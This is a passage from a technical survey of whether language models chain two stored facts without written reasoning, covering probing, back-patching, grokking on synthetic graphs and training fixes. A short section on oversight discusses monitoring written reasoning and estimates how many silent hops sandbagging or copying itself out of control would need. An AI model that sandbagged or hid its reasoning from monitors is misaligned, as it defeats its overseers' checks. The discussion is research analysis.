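A prompt counts as evidence for the second hop if a tiny nudge raises the consistency score, meaning the score's derivative at $\alpha = 0$ is positive. Chance is again 50%. The table gives the share of prompts that meet this criterion at the best layer.

| Evidence | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
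| First hop, compared with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Only the evidence for the first hop, not the second, grows with model size. When Yang and colleagues changed the song, both hops succeeded together in 46% of prompts at 7 billion parameters, against 25% by chance, and this rate did not rise in larger models. When they changed the relation, it rose from 38% in the smallest model to 43% in the largest. They suggest that the flat second hop could explain why Press and colleagues found a constant gap.

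Changing the relation is the more demanding test of the first hop. "Superstition" and "Stevie Wonder" often appear in the same texts, so the song title alone could raise his score. Replacing "singer" with "plagiarist" keeps the title, and the 70-billion-parameter model still recalled Stevie Wonder more strongly after the correct relation in 76% of cases. This is good evidence that the larger model uses the relation as well as the title.

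The second-hop test is weaker, for the same reason as memory injection in GPT-2. Pushing a hidden state toward "Stevie" could make the output more like that of any prompt containing his name, even if the model never looks up his mother. The test also counts only the direction of the change, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one, and the flat trend does not rule out that larger models are better at the second hop. Yang and colleagues also changed only one layer at a time. They note that a model may spread the work over several layers, in which case their figures would be too low.

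The averages again hide large differences between question types. For questions about the national anthem of a country identified by its president, both hops succeeded in 66% to 82% of prompts at every model size. Questions about the president of a country identified by its anthem also showed strong evidence for each hop separately. In both cases the bridge entity is a country, the type that did best in SOCRATES. The two studies used different models and measures, so their agreement makes it more likely that models really do chain through countries.

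### Back-patching and lookups that come too late

*Hopping Too Late* tests whether large models, which usually find the bridge entity, still fail because they find it after the layers that hold the second fact. The researchers studied six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters from the LLaMA and Pythia families. They collected 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and, for each model, dropped those it could answer from a fragment. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model completed either "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". To study failures, they kept questions that the model got wrong even though it answered both single hops correctly.

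To find where each answer appeared, they used Patchscopes, a method that prompts the model to describe its own hidden state. They took a state from the two-hop prompt and inserted it at the placeholder ending another prompt, which lists names with short descriptions. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they counted the state as encoding him. At the end of the first-hop phrase, such as "the performer of Imagine", the method recovered the intermediate answer in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly from early layers. The final answer usually appeared later, in the middle and upper layers at the last word of the prompt.

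The bridge entity, such as John Lennon, was often present even when the model failed. In LLaMA 3 8B, the method found it in 46% of the correctly answered questions and 46% of the incorrectly answered ones, but it first appeared at layer 8.9 on average in the correct ones and 11.9 in the incorrect ones. This fits the idea that some lookups come too late. However, the delay was only 0.2 layers in LLaMA 2 7B, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures, so lateness at this position can't be the whole explanation.

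Back-patching tests the idea by giving the model a second chance at the lookup. For a model with 32 layers, it could work as follows:

1. Run "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" normally, and save the hidden state at one position after a later layer, for example layer 20.
2. Run the same prompt again. At an earlier layer, for example layer 5, replace the state at that position with the saved one.
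3. Let layers 6 to 32 run as usual and generate an answer.
4. Repeat with every pair of a later source layer and an earlier target layer. Count the question as fixed if at least one pair produces "Yoko Ono".

In this example, layers 6 to 20 process the state twice. If the model identifies John Lennon only at layer 15, and the fact about his wife is in layer 10, layer 10 can use his name on the second pass. The method adds no weights or outside information.

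The researchers back-patched separately at the end of the description ("Imagine") and at the last word ("is"). The table shows how many of the failed questions back-patching fixed at each position.

| Model | Layers | Fixed at the end of the description | Fixed at the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 57% | 58% |
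| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 63% | 62% |

The model could therefore answer many of the questions it failed with its existing weights. More layers do not automatically solve the problem, since LLaMA 3 70B has 80 layers and still failed questions that it could answer with a second pass through some of those layers. One would expect this if the model stores the second fact in a limited range of layers.

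The rates are upper limits, though, because the researchers picked the best pair of layers after seeing the answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, and one with 80 layers has 3,160. With that many tries, inserting a state could sometimes produce the right answer by luck, especially a common answer such as a large country. The reported rates have no baseline for these lucky hits. A useful control would insert a state from an unrelated question and count how often any pair produced the right answer.

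The paper also reports that back-patching kept 100% of the correct answers correct. Under the same rule, this means that for each one, at least one pair left the answer correct. A single fixed pair might still make some of them wrong. The researchers acknowledge that back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs work and no one knows in advance which. They expect chain of thought to be far more effective.

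### Invented facts and natural facts

SOCRATES lowers the risk of shortcuts but can't eliminate it, because no one knows everything in a commercial model's training data. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning existing models, from Llama 3 8B to OpenAI's GPT-4o, on invented facts. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. A model cannot have memorised the composite of two newly invented facts, so two-hop accuracy above chance is strong evidence of latent reasoning.

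The models learned the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out the intermediate step. Without written steps, they did no better than chance on pairs of invented facts learned from separate documents. But they could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was a natural one, learned in pretraining. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that Anna, an invented person, likes the programming language Python best. The model already knows that Guido van Rossum created Python, so it may be able to name the creator of Anna's favourite language without writing "Python" first.

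This mixed result shows that large models can sometimes chain facts in a single pass, because no document in their training data could have contained the composite answer about Anna. But a model can also know two facts well enough to answer a question about each and still fail to combine them. The failure on two invented facts can't be due to size alone, since it affected GPT-4o as well as Llama 3 8B.

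One explanation is the limit on depth. A natural fact appears in many contexts during pretraining, and the model may store copies of it in several layers, including some late enough for a second hop. When the model learns an invented fact from a few fine-tuning examples, it may store the fact only in the layers that a single-hop question needs. Another possibility is that a bridge entity must appear in many facts, as Python does and an invented name does not, before a model can both retrieve it in the first hop and use it to begin the second. Rewriting the invented facts in more varied forms is one way to test these explanations.

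Balesni and colleagues conclude from their own results that models can succeed through shortcuts and memorisation rather than reasoning, but also that failures in an artificial experiment can be weak evidence of how models handle what they learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on isolated made-up sentences is very different from pretraining, in which the same fact turns up in many documents.

They studied such a simple task because it matters for oversight. If a model has to write out its intermediate steps, people or other programs can read them and may notice when it plans something harmful. Two-hop questions are so basic that if models fundamentally could not answer them silently, many complex tasks would also require written reasoning. The successes with natural facts weaken this argument, because they show that a model can do at least some intermediate steps without writing them.

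### Two hops with the facts in the prompt

The experiments so far test facts stored in a model's weights. *Physics of Language Models* instead puts every fact in the prompt, so it does not directly test how models combine stored knowledge.

The study covers 64 pretraining runs at 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Sixteen runs trained transformers with the design of Meta's Llama, and half of those added small layers that mix each token's vector with the vectors of the three tokens before it. The other 48 trained linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory. All the results are for base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions or reason.

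The task has seven short sentences. Suppose the first three state that Ann was born in 1987, Ben in 1962 and Carla in 2004. Each of the next three links a new person to one of them, for example "Dev was born in the same year as Ben". The last sentence is a question about the birth year of one of the new people, such as Dev. A model that picks one of the three years at random scores 33.3%.

Nearly every model stayed within five points of that figure. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when the researcher spread 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text among the sentences. If a model follows the link in a share $p$ of cases and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is

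$$p + \frac{1-p}{3}.$$

An accuracy of 50% then gives $p = 0.25$, so even the best models may have followed the link only a quarter of the time.

The models could read the individual facts. In a one-hop version with five birth years and no background text, every configuration scored at least 99.1%. Replacing birth years with cities or college names did not fix the two-hop failures, and neither did changing the wording.

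The limit on depth explains much less here than it does for stored facts. Attention could copy Ben's year to Dev's sentence in one layer and from there to the question in a later one, and the smallest of these models has 24 layers. More likely, ordinary web text did not teach the models to do this. The paper makes a similar point about architecture in general, that a network may be able to represent a computation that it never learns in training.

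Models do better on other tests that put the facts in the prompt, but some of those tests are easier. Yang and colleagues mention that models can complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" after reading that Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula and that he sings the song. Only one mother appears in that prompt, so a model could copy her name without following any link. The birth-year task offers three possible years, so a model that only copied one would be guessing. Balesni and colleagues found that their models could combine invented facts that appeared together in the prompt. Those models had more training than the ones in *Physics of Language Models*. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 times as many tokens as that paper's 8-billion-parameter models, and then trained it further to follow instructions.

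### Frontier models without written reasoning in 2026

The newest commercial models can chain many more hops than any of these. In an informal test posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, Subramani gave 24 multi-hop questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and told them to answer immediately. According to OpenAI's interface, neither model used any reasoning tokens, the steps such models normally write out before answering. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions.

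Four of the questions are progressively longer versions of one question, which asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The shortest version identifies the inventor as the namesake of Belgrade's airport. The second replaces "Belgrade" with a description of it as the capital farthest downstream on the Danube. The third also describes the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and the fourth describes Ulm as the birthplace of Albert Einstein. The table counts each retrieval as one hop and the letter counting as another.

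| Starting point | Hops | Astra | Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

All four questions have the same answer, so a general tendency to guess that element can't explain why accuracy falls as the chain grows. Subramani also wrote many of the questions himself, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them. The difference between the Danube and Ulm versions is small enough to be chance, but the drop after adding Einstein is too large for that. Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the longer chain may matter more than the difficulty of that hop. His name could also push the model toward the wrong element, einsteinium.

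Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. He acknowledges that he wrote the questions himself, chose the most instructive ones for his main table, and calculated no error bars. Sampling one question 50 times measures how reliably a model answers that question, but not how well it would answer others with the same number of hops. The model may also use associations to skip some hops, although Subramani thinks this is unlikely for most of the questions.

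Broader measurements also show a large jump. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and output formats that prevent written reasoning before the answer. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes correctly half the time. According to Subramani, earlier models seemed to reach only two to three minutes without written reasoning.

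In a follow-up on the same tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimates Astra's time horizon at between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The researchers had previously predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra clearly improved on tasks that need several steps in sequence, including one that requires following a chain of look-ups. The range is wide because Astra solves nearly everything in the test suite, so few tasks are hard enough to show its limit. The difficulty ratings are also uncertain, because Redwood Research had human solving times for only some of the benchmarks and used a language model's estimates for others.

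Astra can silently solve some mathematics problems that take people half an hour, but Subramani thinks a person who knew the relevant facts could answer the factual questions it misses in less than two minutes. Chaining facts therefore still seems unusually hard for Astra compared with other silent reasoning, and a time horizon does not measure how many hops a model can make.

Astra's architecture may partly explain the jump. Fortune (2026), following a report in The Information, describes Astra as using recurrent depth, in which a transformer runs some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. This could help with the failure that back-patching exposed. If an early layer holds a fact about the bridge entity, but the model identifies that entity only in a later layer, the next loop takes the result back to the early layer. A looped model learns in training to do what back-patching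 does by hand for one position and one pair of layers.

Subramani favours this explanation, although he notes that looping seems to have less than doubled the number of sequential steps. He reports that OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, which he finds unsatisfying without a mechanism. No published experiment settles the question. Astra differs from Sol in more than one way, and outside researchers cannot train a version of it without the loops. The comparison with GPT-2 is even less controlled, because size, training data, further training and architecture all changed together.

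The loops also matter for oversight, because they let a model do more work between one written word and the next. Fortune reports that AI safety experts worry about losing the ability to monitor such reasoning, while OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm. Subramani guesses that a model would need at most about three silent hops for simple sandbagging, in which it deliberately does badly on a test, and many more to copy itself out of its developer's control. If his guess is right, Astra can already chain enough steps for simple sandbagging without writing any of them down.

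## Small transformers trained from scratch on invented facts

Training a model from scratch on invented facts rules out the shortcuts that pretrained GPT-2 can pick up from web text. If every relation leads to an entity picked at random from 2,000, knowing the relation alone barely helps the model guess the answer. The model can still memorise composite facts, but only those in its training set, which the researchers know in full. If it reliably answers two-hop questions whose composite facts aren't in that set, it must have derived the answers from other facts.

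### The standard design

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design that many later studies have copied. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*. Its main experiment uses a random graph of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of the relations, each leading to another random entity, which gives 40,000 atomic facts. The split, which Venuto and Venuto later adopted, makes 95% of these facts in-distribution. The model trains on all the atomic facts and a sample of the two-hop facts that follow from the in-distribution ones.

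Every entity and relation is a single token. An atomic example has an entity and a relation, and the model has to predict the entity they lead to. A two-hop example has an entity and two relations but leaves out the bridge entity. The model has GPT-2's design, with 8 layers, a width of 768 and 12 attention heads. It has fewer layers than GPT-2 small and a tiny vocabulary, so it has just under 60 million parameters, somewhat below the usual range for a GPT-2-class model.

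The training data contain only symbols, but names make the tests easier to follow. Suppose the graph includes these four facts:

- Ada's mentor is Bo (in-distribution).
- Eli's neighbour is Bo (out-of-distribution).
- Bo's landlord is Cyd (in-distribution).
- Bo's rival is Dov (out-of-distribution).

Two of the facts lead to Bo and two start from him, so they combine into four questions. The last column gives the estimated number of questions of each type in the whole graph.

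| Question | First hop | Second hop | Answer | Questions of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the landlord of Ada's mentor? | In-distribution | In-distribution | Cyd | 722,000 |
| Who is the landlord of Eli's neighbour? | Out-of-distribution | In-distribution | Cyd | 38,000 |
| Who is the rival of Ada's mentor? | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Dov | 38,000 |
| Who is the rival of Eli's neighbour? | Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Dov | 2,000 |

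The training set for the main run contains about 273,600 two-hop examples, or 38% of the 722,000 that combine two in-distribution facts. The researchers test the model on combinations from the other 62%. If one of these is the landlord of Ada's mentor, Bo, the model has probably been trained on "Ada's mentor" with other second relations and on "Bo's landlord" with other descriptions of Bo, but never on the two together. The model has also learned that Eli's neighbour is Bo and that Bo's rival is Dov, but no training example combines either fact with another.

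### Late success and lasting failure

After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99% of its training examples correctly, but its accuracy on new in-distribution combinations had never exceeded 9.2%. That is far above the 0.05% expected from picking one of 2,000 entities at random, but low enough to show that the model had mostly memorised its training examples. In a clear case of grokking, further training on the same examples raised accuracy on the new combinations to nearly 100%, which took about 50 times as many steps as fitting the training set. Accuracy on questions that combine two out-of-distribution facts stayed at zero even after 2 million steps, or roughly 3,300 passes through the training data.

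The speed of grokking depended on the ratio

$$\phi = \frac{\text{two-hop training examples}}{\text{in-distribution atomic facts}},$$

which is 7.2 in the main run. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training set. Changing the number of entities while keeping the ratio fixed made no such difference. Larger models needed fewer steps but showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that the mix of the training data matters more than the amount, contrary to earlier work that explained grokking by a critical amount of data.

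The slower run, at a ratio of 7.2, is better evidence of a general method than the fastest run, at 18. Each in-distribution fact in this graph leads to about 19 others, so the ratio can't go much above 19. At 18 the training set already contains some 95% of the possible combinations, while at 7.2 it contains well under half.

*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) reports that doubling the number of two-hop examples, from two to four per atomic fact, raised its baseline models' accuracy on in-distribution questions but not on questions about out-of-distribution facts.

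### Two stages in one pass

Wang and colleagues combined the logit lens with a form of activation patching to find out how the model reaches its answers. They ran 300 two-hop training examples through checkpoints from different points in training. They replaced internal states with states from runs that had one token changed, for example "Ada, cousin, landlord" instead of "Ada, mentor, landlord", and counted how often each swap changed the prediction.

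After grokking, the forward pass has two stages that meet at layer 5. The lower layers look up Ada's mentor, Bo, and store Bo's identity in the vector at "mentor", while keeping "landlord" available at its own position. The upper layers use both to look up Bo's landlord, Cyd, whose identity ends up in the vector at the last position.

When grokking began, the logit lens could already read Bo at layer 5, but swapping that state hardly affected the answer. Swapping it had more effect as training went on, which suggests that the model was gradually building the second stage. Wang and colleagues infer that the model had until then mostly memorised a direct link from "Ada, mentor, landlord" to Cyd. These were training examples, so the model answered them correctly throughout, even as its way of reaching the answer changed.

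They explain the change of route by the cost of storage. Suppose there are $A$ atomic facts, nearly all of them in-distribution. Memorising means storing every atomic fact and every two-hop training example, whereas the two-stage route needs at most two copies of each atomic fact:

$$N_{\text{memorise}} \approx (1+\phi)A, \qquad N_{\text{chain}} \le 2A.$$

At a ratio of 7.2, memorising takes more than four times as much storage as chaining. Training includes weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights, which favours the solution that stores less. The advantage of chaining grows with $\phi$ but does not depend on $A$, which matches the results for the ratio and the size of the graph. Stronger weight decay also made grokking faster, as expected under this explanation. However, the number of stored facts is only a rough measure of a network's complexity.

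### Why one copy of a fact isn't enough

The limit on depth explains why the two-stage route needs a second copy of a fact. "Bo's rival is Dov" appears in training only as an atomic fact, which the lower layers can store and look up alone. In "the rival of Ada's mentor", the model doesn't identify Bo until layer 5, so the upper layers would need their own copy of the fact. No training example rewards the model for storing one there.

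"Bo's landlord is Cyd" is different because the training set includes questions that rely on it, such as "Who is the landlord of Fay's cousin?", where Fay's cousin is also Bo. To answer these by first identifying Bo, the model has to store a copy of the fact about his landlord in its upper layers, and it can then use that copy to find the landlord of Ada's mentor too.

Wang and colleagues checked the lower layers on out-of-distribution questions and found the correct bridge entity at layer 5. The model therefore completes the first hop even when it has only seen that fact on its own, but it fails on the second.

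This explanation is supported by another task, in which they trained the same kind of model to compare two entities, for example to predict whether Ada is younger than Bo. The task also requires two stored facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers can do both at once from a single copy of the facts. The model again generalised late, but this time it also succeeded with out-of-distribution facts. It can evidently use a fact that it never had to combine with another in training, provided that the lower layers can look it up.

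In a harder version, the researchers left out the ages of some entities and gave the model only comparisons with other entities. Deriving the answer to a test question required a proof through two intermediate entities. The model still answered 99.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It had inferred most of the missing ages during training, so it could look up two ages and compare them without working through the proof. A correct answer to a multi-step question may therefore reflect steps the model took during training rather than in the forward pass.

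### The first hop can be new, the second cannot

The out-of-distribution test in Wang and colleagues' study uses two out-of-distribution facts in every question, so accuracy alone can't show which of them causes the failure. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, added the mixed questions. They trained an 8-layer model from scratch on a graph of the same size, also at a ratio of 7.2, for up to three weeks. It learned in three phases:

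1. It memorised the training examples.
2. It began to answer new combinations of in-distribution facts, such as the landlord of Ada's mentor.
3. Much later, it learned to answer questions whose first hop is out-of-distribution, such as the landlord of Eli's neighbour.

It never learned to answer either question about Bo's rival.

The left-to-right mask helps explain this asymmetry. It makes the vector at "neighbour" identical in the atomic example and the two-hop question, so training on the atomic fact directly shapes the state used in the two-hop question. The second hop doesn't benefit in this way, because Bo is a token at the start of the input in the atomic example "Bo, rival", whereas in the two-hop question a hidden state in the middle of the network represents him.

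The upper layers have only learned to use Bo's vector as it appears after in-distribution facts such as Ada's, so the vector that results from "Eli, neighbour" has to become similar to it. Ye and colleagues found that this similarity rose with accuracy in the third phase. The model reached that phase when 80% of the atomic facts were in-distribution, but not when the share was 50% or 30%.

Ye and colleagues call this success with new first hops illusory because it is a side effect of training on atomic facts. That seems too harsh, since the model does appear to chain these facts, however it learned to. When they moved the layer-5 vector for a bridge entity into a different question, the model often gave the answer that followed from that entity, including when the vector came from an out-of-distribution fact.

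They removed every two-hop training example that used certain in-distribution facts as the second hop, but kept those facts in the training set as atomic facts and as first hops. The model then failed on questions that needed those facts as second hops, while its other answers were unaffected. It also learned facts sooner when they appeared more often as second hops. The model therefore needs training examples that use each fact as a second hop, and general training in combining facts is not enough.

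The same rule held in a smaller graph with three-hop questions. The model could handle an out-of-distribution fact in the first hop but not in the second or third.

A model can answer two-hop questions without being able to answer the single-hop questions behind them. Ye and colleagues trained one model on two-hop examples but left out the in-distribution atomic facts that those examples combine. At first the model could answer some single-hop questions, such as who Ada's mentor is. It later got worse at these while improving on new two-hop questions, and lost much of its single-hop ability. The compositionality gap would leave out many of its two-hop successes because the model fails the single hops in those questions.

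### What the upper layers learn from atomic facts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-layer model on the same kind of data for 3.5 million steps in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. The model reached nearly 100% accuracy on new in-distribution combinations and more than 80% on questions with an out-of-distribution first hop. Its accuracy stayed close to zero on questions with an out-of-distribution second hop.

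They argue that training on atomic facts doesn't teach the upper layers to look up answers. By layer 5, the lower layers have already turned "Bo, rival" into a vector for Dov, so the upper layers only learn to convert that vector into a prediction.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the vector in the last layer, $h^L$, from the vector in an earlier layer, $h^\ell$, with a single matrix:

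$$h^{L} \approx W h^{\ell}.$$

The prediction from layer 5 was almost perfect for atomic facts, so the upper layers did little more than a linear conversion. It was clearly worse for two-hop questions, as expected if the upper layers still had to combine Bo with "landlord".

They also blocked attention from the last relation to the position that holds Bo's identity, three layers at a time. Blocking it in layers 6 to 8 only slightly affected accuracy on atomic facts but cut two-hop accuracy to nearly zero. Blocking it in the lower layers reduced accuracy on atomic facts and had almost no effect on two-hop questions. The model therefore looks up a fact in different layers depending on which hop it is needed for.

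The most direct evidence came from further training. Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers to produce "Dov" from the hidden states for "Bo" and "rival", without adding any two-hop examples. This substantially improved the model's answers to questions with out-of-distribution second hops.

This diagnosis is close to Wang and colleagues' explanation that the upper layers lack a copy of the fact. Zhang and colleagues describe the upper layers as specialised in mapping rather than reasoning, but that applies only to facts the model has never practised as second hops. The same layers successfully look up Bo's landlord, so they can do a lookup but lack a usable copy of particular facts. Looped models and altered training formats like the one Venuto and Venuto test are two ways to address this.

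### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

Zhang and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the model while it was still memorising its training examples. The final answer already had a significant probability at the last position, although the bridge entity was not yet clearly visible. In the example, Cyd would appear before Bo, so the model could hardly be using Bo to find Cyd. Once the model began to generalise, the bridge entity was visible at layer 5 and the answer emerged only in later layers.

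This seems to conflict with the other two studies. Wang and colleagues found that the bridge entity was readable when grokking began, and Ye and colleagues could read it in 92.1% of cases during memorisation when the first hop was in-distribution. The studies may have looked at different moments in training, and they used different measures. Zhang and colleagues plotted the bridge entity's probability, while Wang and colleagues used its rank. An entity can rank first among 2,200 tokens even when its probability is low.

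The studies agree that a memorising model makes little use of the bridge entity. When Ye and colleagues transferred the layer-5 vector from one question to another during the memorisation phase, the transfer almost never worked, even though they could usually read the bridge entity there with the logit lens. Finding the bridge entity this way is therefore not good evidence that a model is chaining facts, though failing to find it is some evidence of memorisation.

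Late generalisation doesn't prove that a model uses the bridge entity. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that share weights between layers. They added training examples that used each out-of-distribution fact as a second hop but never as a first hop. The learning curve looked like ordinary grokking, but the logit lens did not find the correct bridge entity when the model answered correctly. On its own, this is weak evidence that the model didn't use the bridge entity, since Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a model can use one in a form that the lens can't read.

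He and colleagues strengthened the claim with a follow-up in which they trained their models further on 2,000 new atomic facts. The model without a visible bridge entity memorised the facts but couldn't combine them with old ones. Models with a visible bridge entity could use a new fact as a first hop almost at once, but not as a second hop. So the asymmetry between hops can persist even when layers share weights, at least for facts learned after the main training.

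### Invented people in English sentences

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) used English biographies instead of symbols. They invented 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy and six attributes such as birthday, birth city and employer. They divided the people into two groups of 50,000, and each person's friend and enemy belonged to the same group as that person.

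They trained GPT-2 small from scratch on five differently worded biographies of every person. The training text also included two-hop statements, but only about one group, the exposed group. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about 75% of the exposed people and tested it on the other 25% and on the held-out group.

When its training text contained no two-hop statements, the model answered 97% of the single-hop questions in both tests but only about 1% of the two-hop questions. Gaps in its knowledge explain little of the two-hop failure. It named friends and enemies correctly about 86% of the time and got other attributes right at least 92% of the time, so it would have answered around 80% of the two-hop questions correctly if it had reliably combined the two facts. GPT-2 medium and large did no better on the held-out group.

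Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of adding text. The table shows two-hop accuracy for five versions of the training text. The structured version of a statement lists the person, the relations and the answer after special markers.

| Two-hop statements in the training text | Exposed people | Held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Friend named ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") | 2% | 2% |
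| Friend not named ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford") | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds of sentence | 68% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as structured data | 76% | 1% |

The last of the nine versions did best. For exposed people, it correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions whose single hops it got right, a compositionality gap of 40%. For held-out people, the gap was 100% in every version. A model with Meta's Llama architecture and the same number of parameters showed the same difference between the two groups. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can answer two-hop questions about people only if its pretraining data includes those people in two-hop contexts.

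The model may succeed on exposed people by recalling memorised answers rather than by chaining facts. The test questions did not appear in fine-tuning, but the pretraining text could contain their answers. A model that has memorised "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" can answer a question about the birthplace of Marcus's friend without identifying Delia Crane.

Memorisation would also explain why sentences that name the friend are useless on their own. In those sentences her name comes just before the city, so the model can learn to predict the city from her name without linking it directly to Marcus. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1 to 2% even for exposed people. This fits memorised two-hop facts, but it could also be because the model lacks a third copy of the facts it would need. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations specific to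 each person rather than a reusable way of combining facts. Researchers could distinguish between the two by leaving some two-hop facts about exposed people out of the pretraining text, as Wang and colleagues did with most of their in-distribution combinations.

The failure with held-out people is more informative because memorisation can't hide it. It shows that models also fail to combine two out-of-distribution facts when the facts are English sentences with multi-token names. But no held-out person appears in any two-hop statement, so both hops of every held-out question are out-of-distribution. The experiment therefore can't show whether models would succeed in English when only the first hop is out-of-distribution, as they do with symbols.

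### From symbols to natural text

Each entity in the symbolic graphs has its own token, while names in natural text usually take several tokens and share parts with other names. This difference probably matters little. Wang and colleagues tested it by giving every entity a first and a last name, each shared with up to 39 other entities. The model took longer to generalise to new in-distribution combinations, but it always did.

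In the main run, the model generalised only after more than 1,000 passes through a small, fixed set of examples. Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only a few times, so the symbolic experiments don't show how soon, if ever, the same generalisation would happen in ordinary pretraining.

No one knows what ratio of two-hop to atomic facts would be realistic. Ye and colleagues argue that their high ratio is plausible because natural text probably contains more chains of facts than isolated facts. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of only about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHop, the source of the generated prompts for pretrained GPT-2. But 2WikiMultiHop is a question dataset, not a sample of web text, so its ratio is weak evidence of how often ordinary documents combine two facts. Zhang and colleagues put the minimum ratio for grokking at about 5.4. To reach 7.2 with real facts,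 they had to extract an unusually dense part of Wikidata, built around 100 well-connected people.

Random graphs also lack the regularities of real knowledge. Countries have capitals, people have birthplaces, and documents mention related facts together and in many wordings. These regularities create shortcuts, but they may also help a model learn to chain facts. Natural text has no clear boundary between facts that appear in combinations and facts that appear alone. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts occurring together in long documents could replace explicit two-hop statements.

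The asymmetry between hops may also explain why Balesni and colleagues' fine-tuned models could sometimes chain an invented fact with a natural one, but not two invented facts from separate documents. In the question about Anna's favourite programming language, only the first hop is new, and pretraining may well have trained the models to use the fact about Python's creator as a second hop. Balesni and colleagues could not check this because they did not control the pretraining data.

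## Changes to data and architecture that restore chaining

If a model trained from scratch can't name the rival of Ada's mentor because its upper layers lack the fact about Bo's rival, putting that fact there should repair the chain. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an 8-layer model. After each pass through the training data, they fed the input embeddings of every atomic fact, such as "Bo" and "rival", directly into layer 5 and trained the upper four layers to output the answer. Without any added two-hop examples, accuracy on questions where only the second fact is out-of-distribution rose from almost zero to nearly 100%.

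This strongly supports the explanation, but the repair also reduced accuracy from over 80% to about 6% on questions where only the first fact is out-of-distribution, such as the landlord of Eli's neighbour. On questions with two out-of-distribution facts, accuracy reached only about 4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that learning each atomic fact in two different forms caused interference in the upper layers. When they removed atomic facts from ordinary training and trained the two halves of the network on them separately, accuracy on the two types of question rose to 25% and 15% respectively. The upper layers therefore need to hold the second fact and also receive the bridge entity from the lower layers in a form they can use.

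### A placeholder at the second-hop position

Venuto and Venuto tried to restore chaining by changing only the training data. They used the same 8-layer design on a smaller graph of 200 entities and 20 relations. Every entity has all 20 relations, which gives 4,000 atomic facts, about 3,800 in-distribution and 200 out-of-distribution. The training set has 12.6 two-hop examples per in-distribution fact, or roughly 48,000 in total, which covers about two thirds of the possible combinations of in-distribution facts.

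Their change was to show every atomic fact a second time, behind a placeholder token that carries no information.

| Example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact | Bo | rival | Dov | |
| Atomic fact with placeholder | placeholder | Bo | rival | Dov |
| Two-hop question | Ada | mentor | rival | Dov |

In the two-hop question, the model identifies Bo at position 2 and combines this with "rival" at position 3. The placeholder moves "Bo" and "rival" to those positions. The training set still contains no two-hop example that uses an out-of-distribution fact.

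Accuracy on questions that combine two out-of-distribution facts stayed near zero with the original training data, but with the placeholder examples it rose late in training, as in grokking, and eventually reached 100%. A graph of this size has only about 200 such questions, but a random guess would be right only once in 200 tries, so luck can't explain the result.

Venuto and Venuto then removed one part of the training data at a time:

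- When only out-of-distribution facts appeared behind the placeholder, the model failed on out-of-distribution questions.
- When all in-distribution facts but only some out-of-distribution facts appeared behind it, the model succeeded on part of the out-of-distribution questions.
- When they removed all two-hop examples, the model failed on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution questions.

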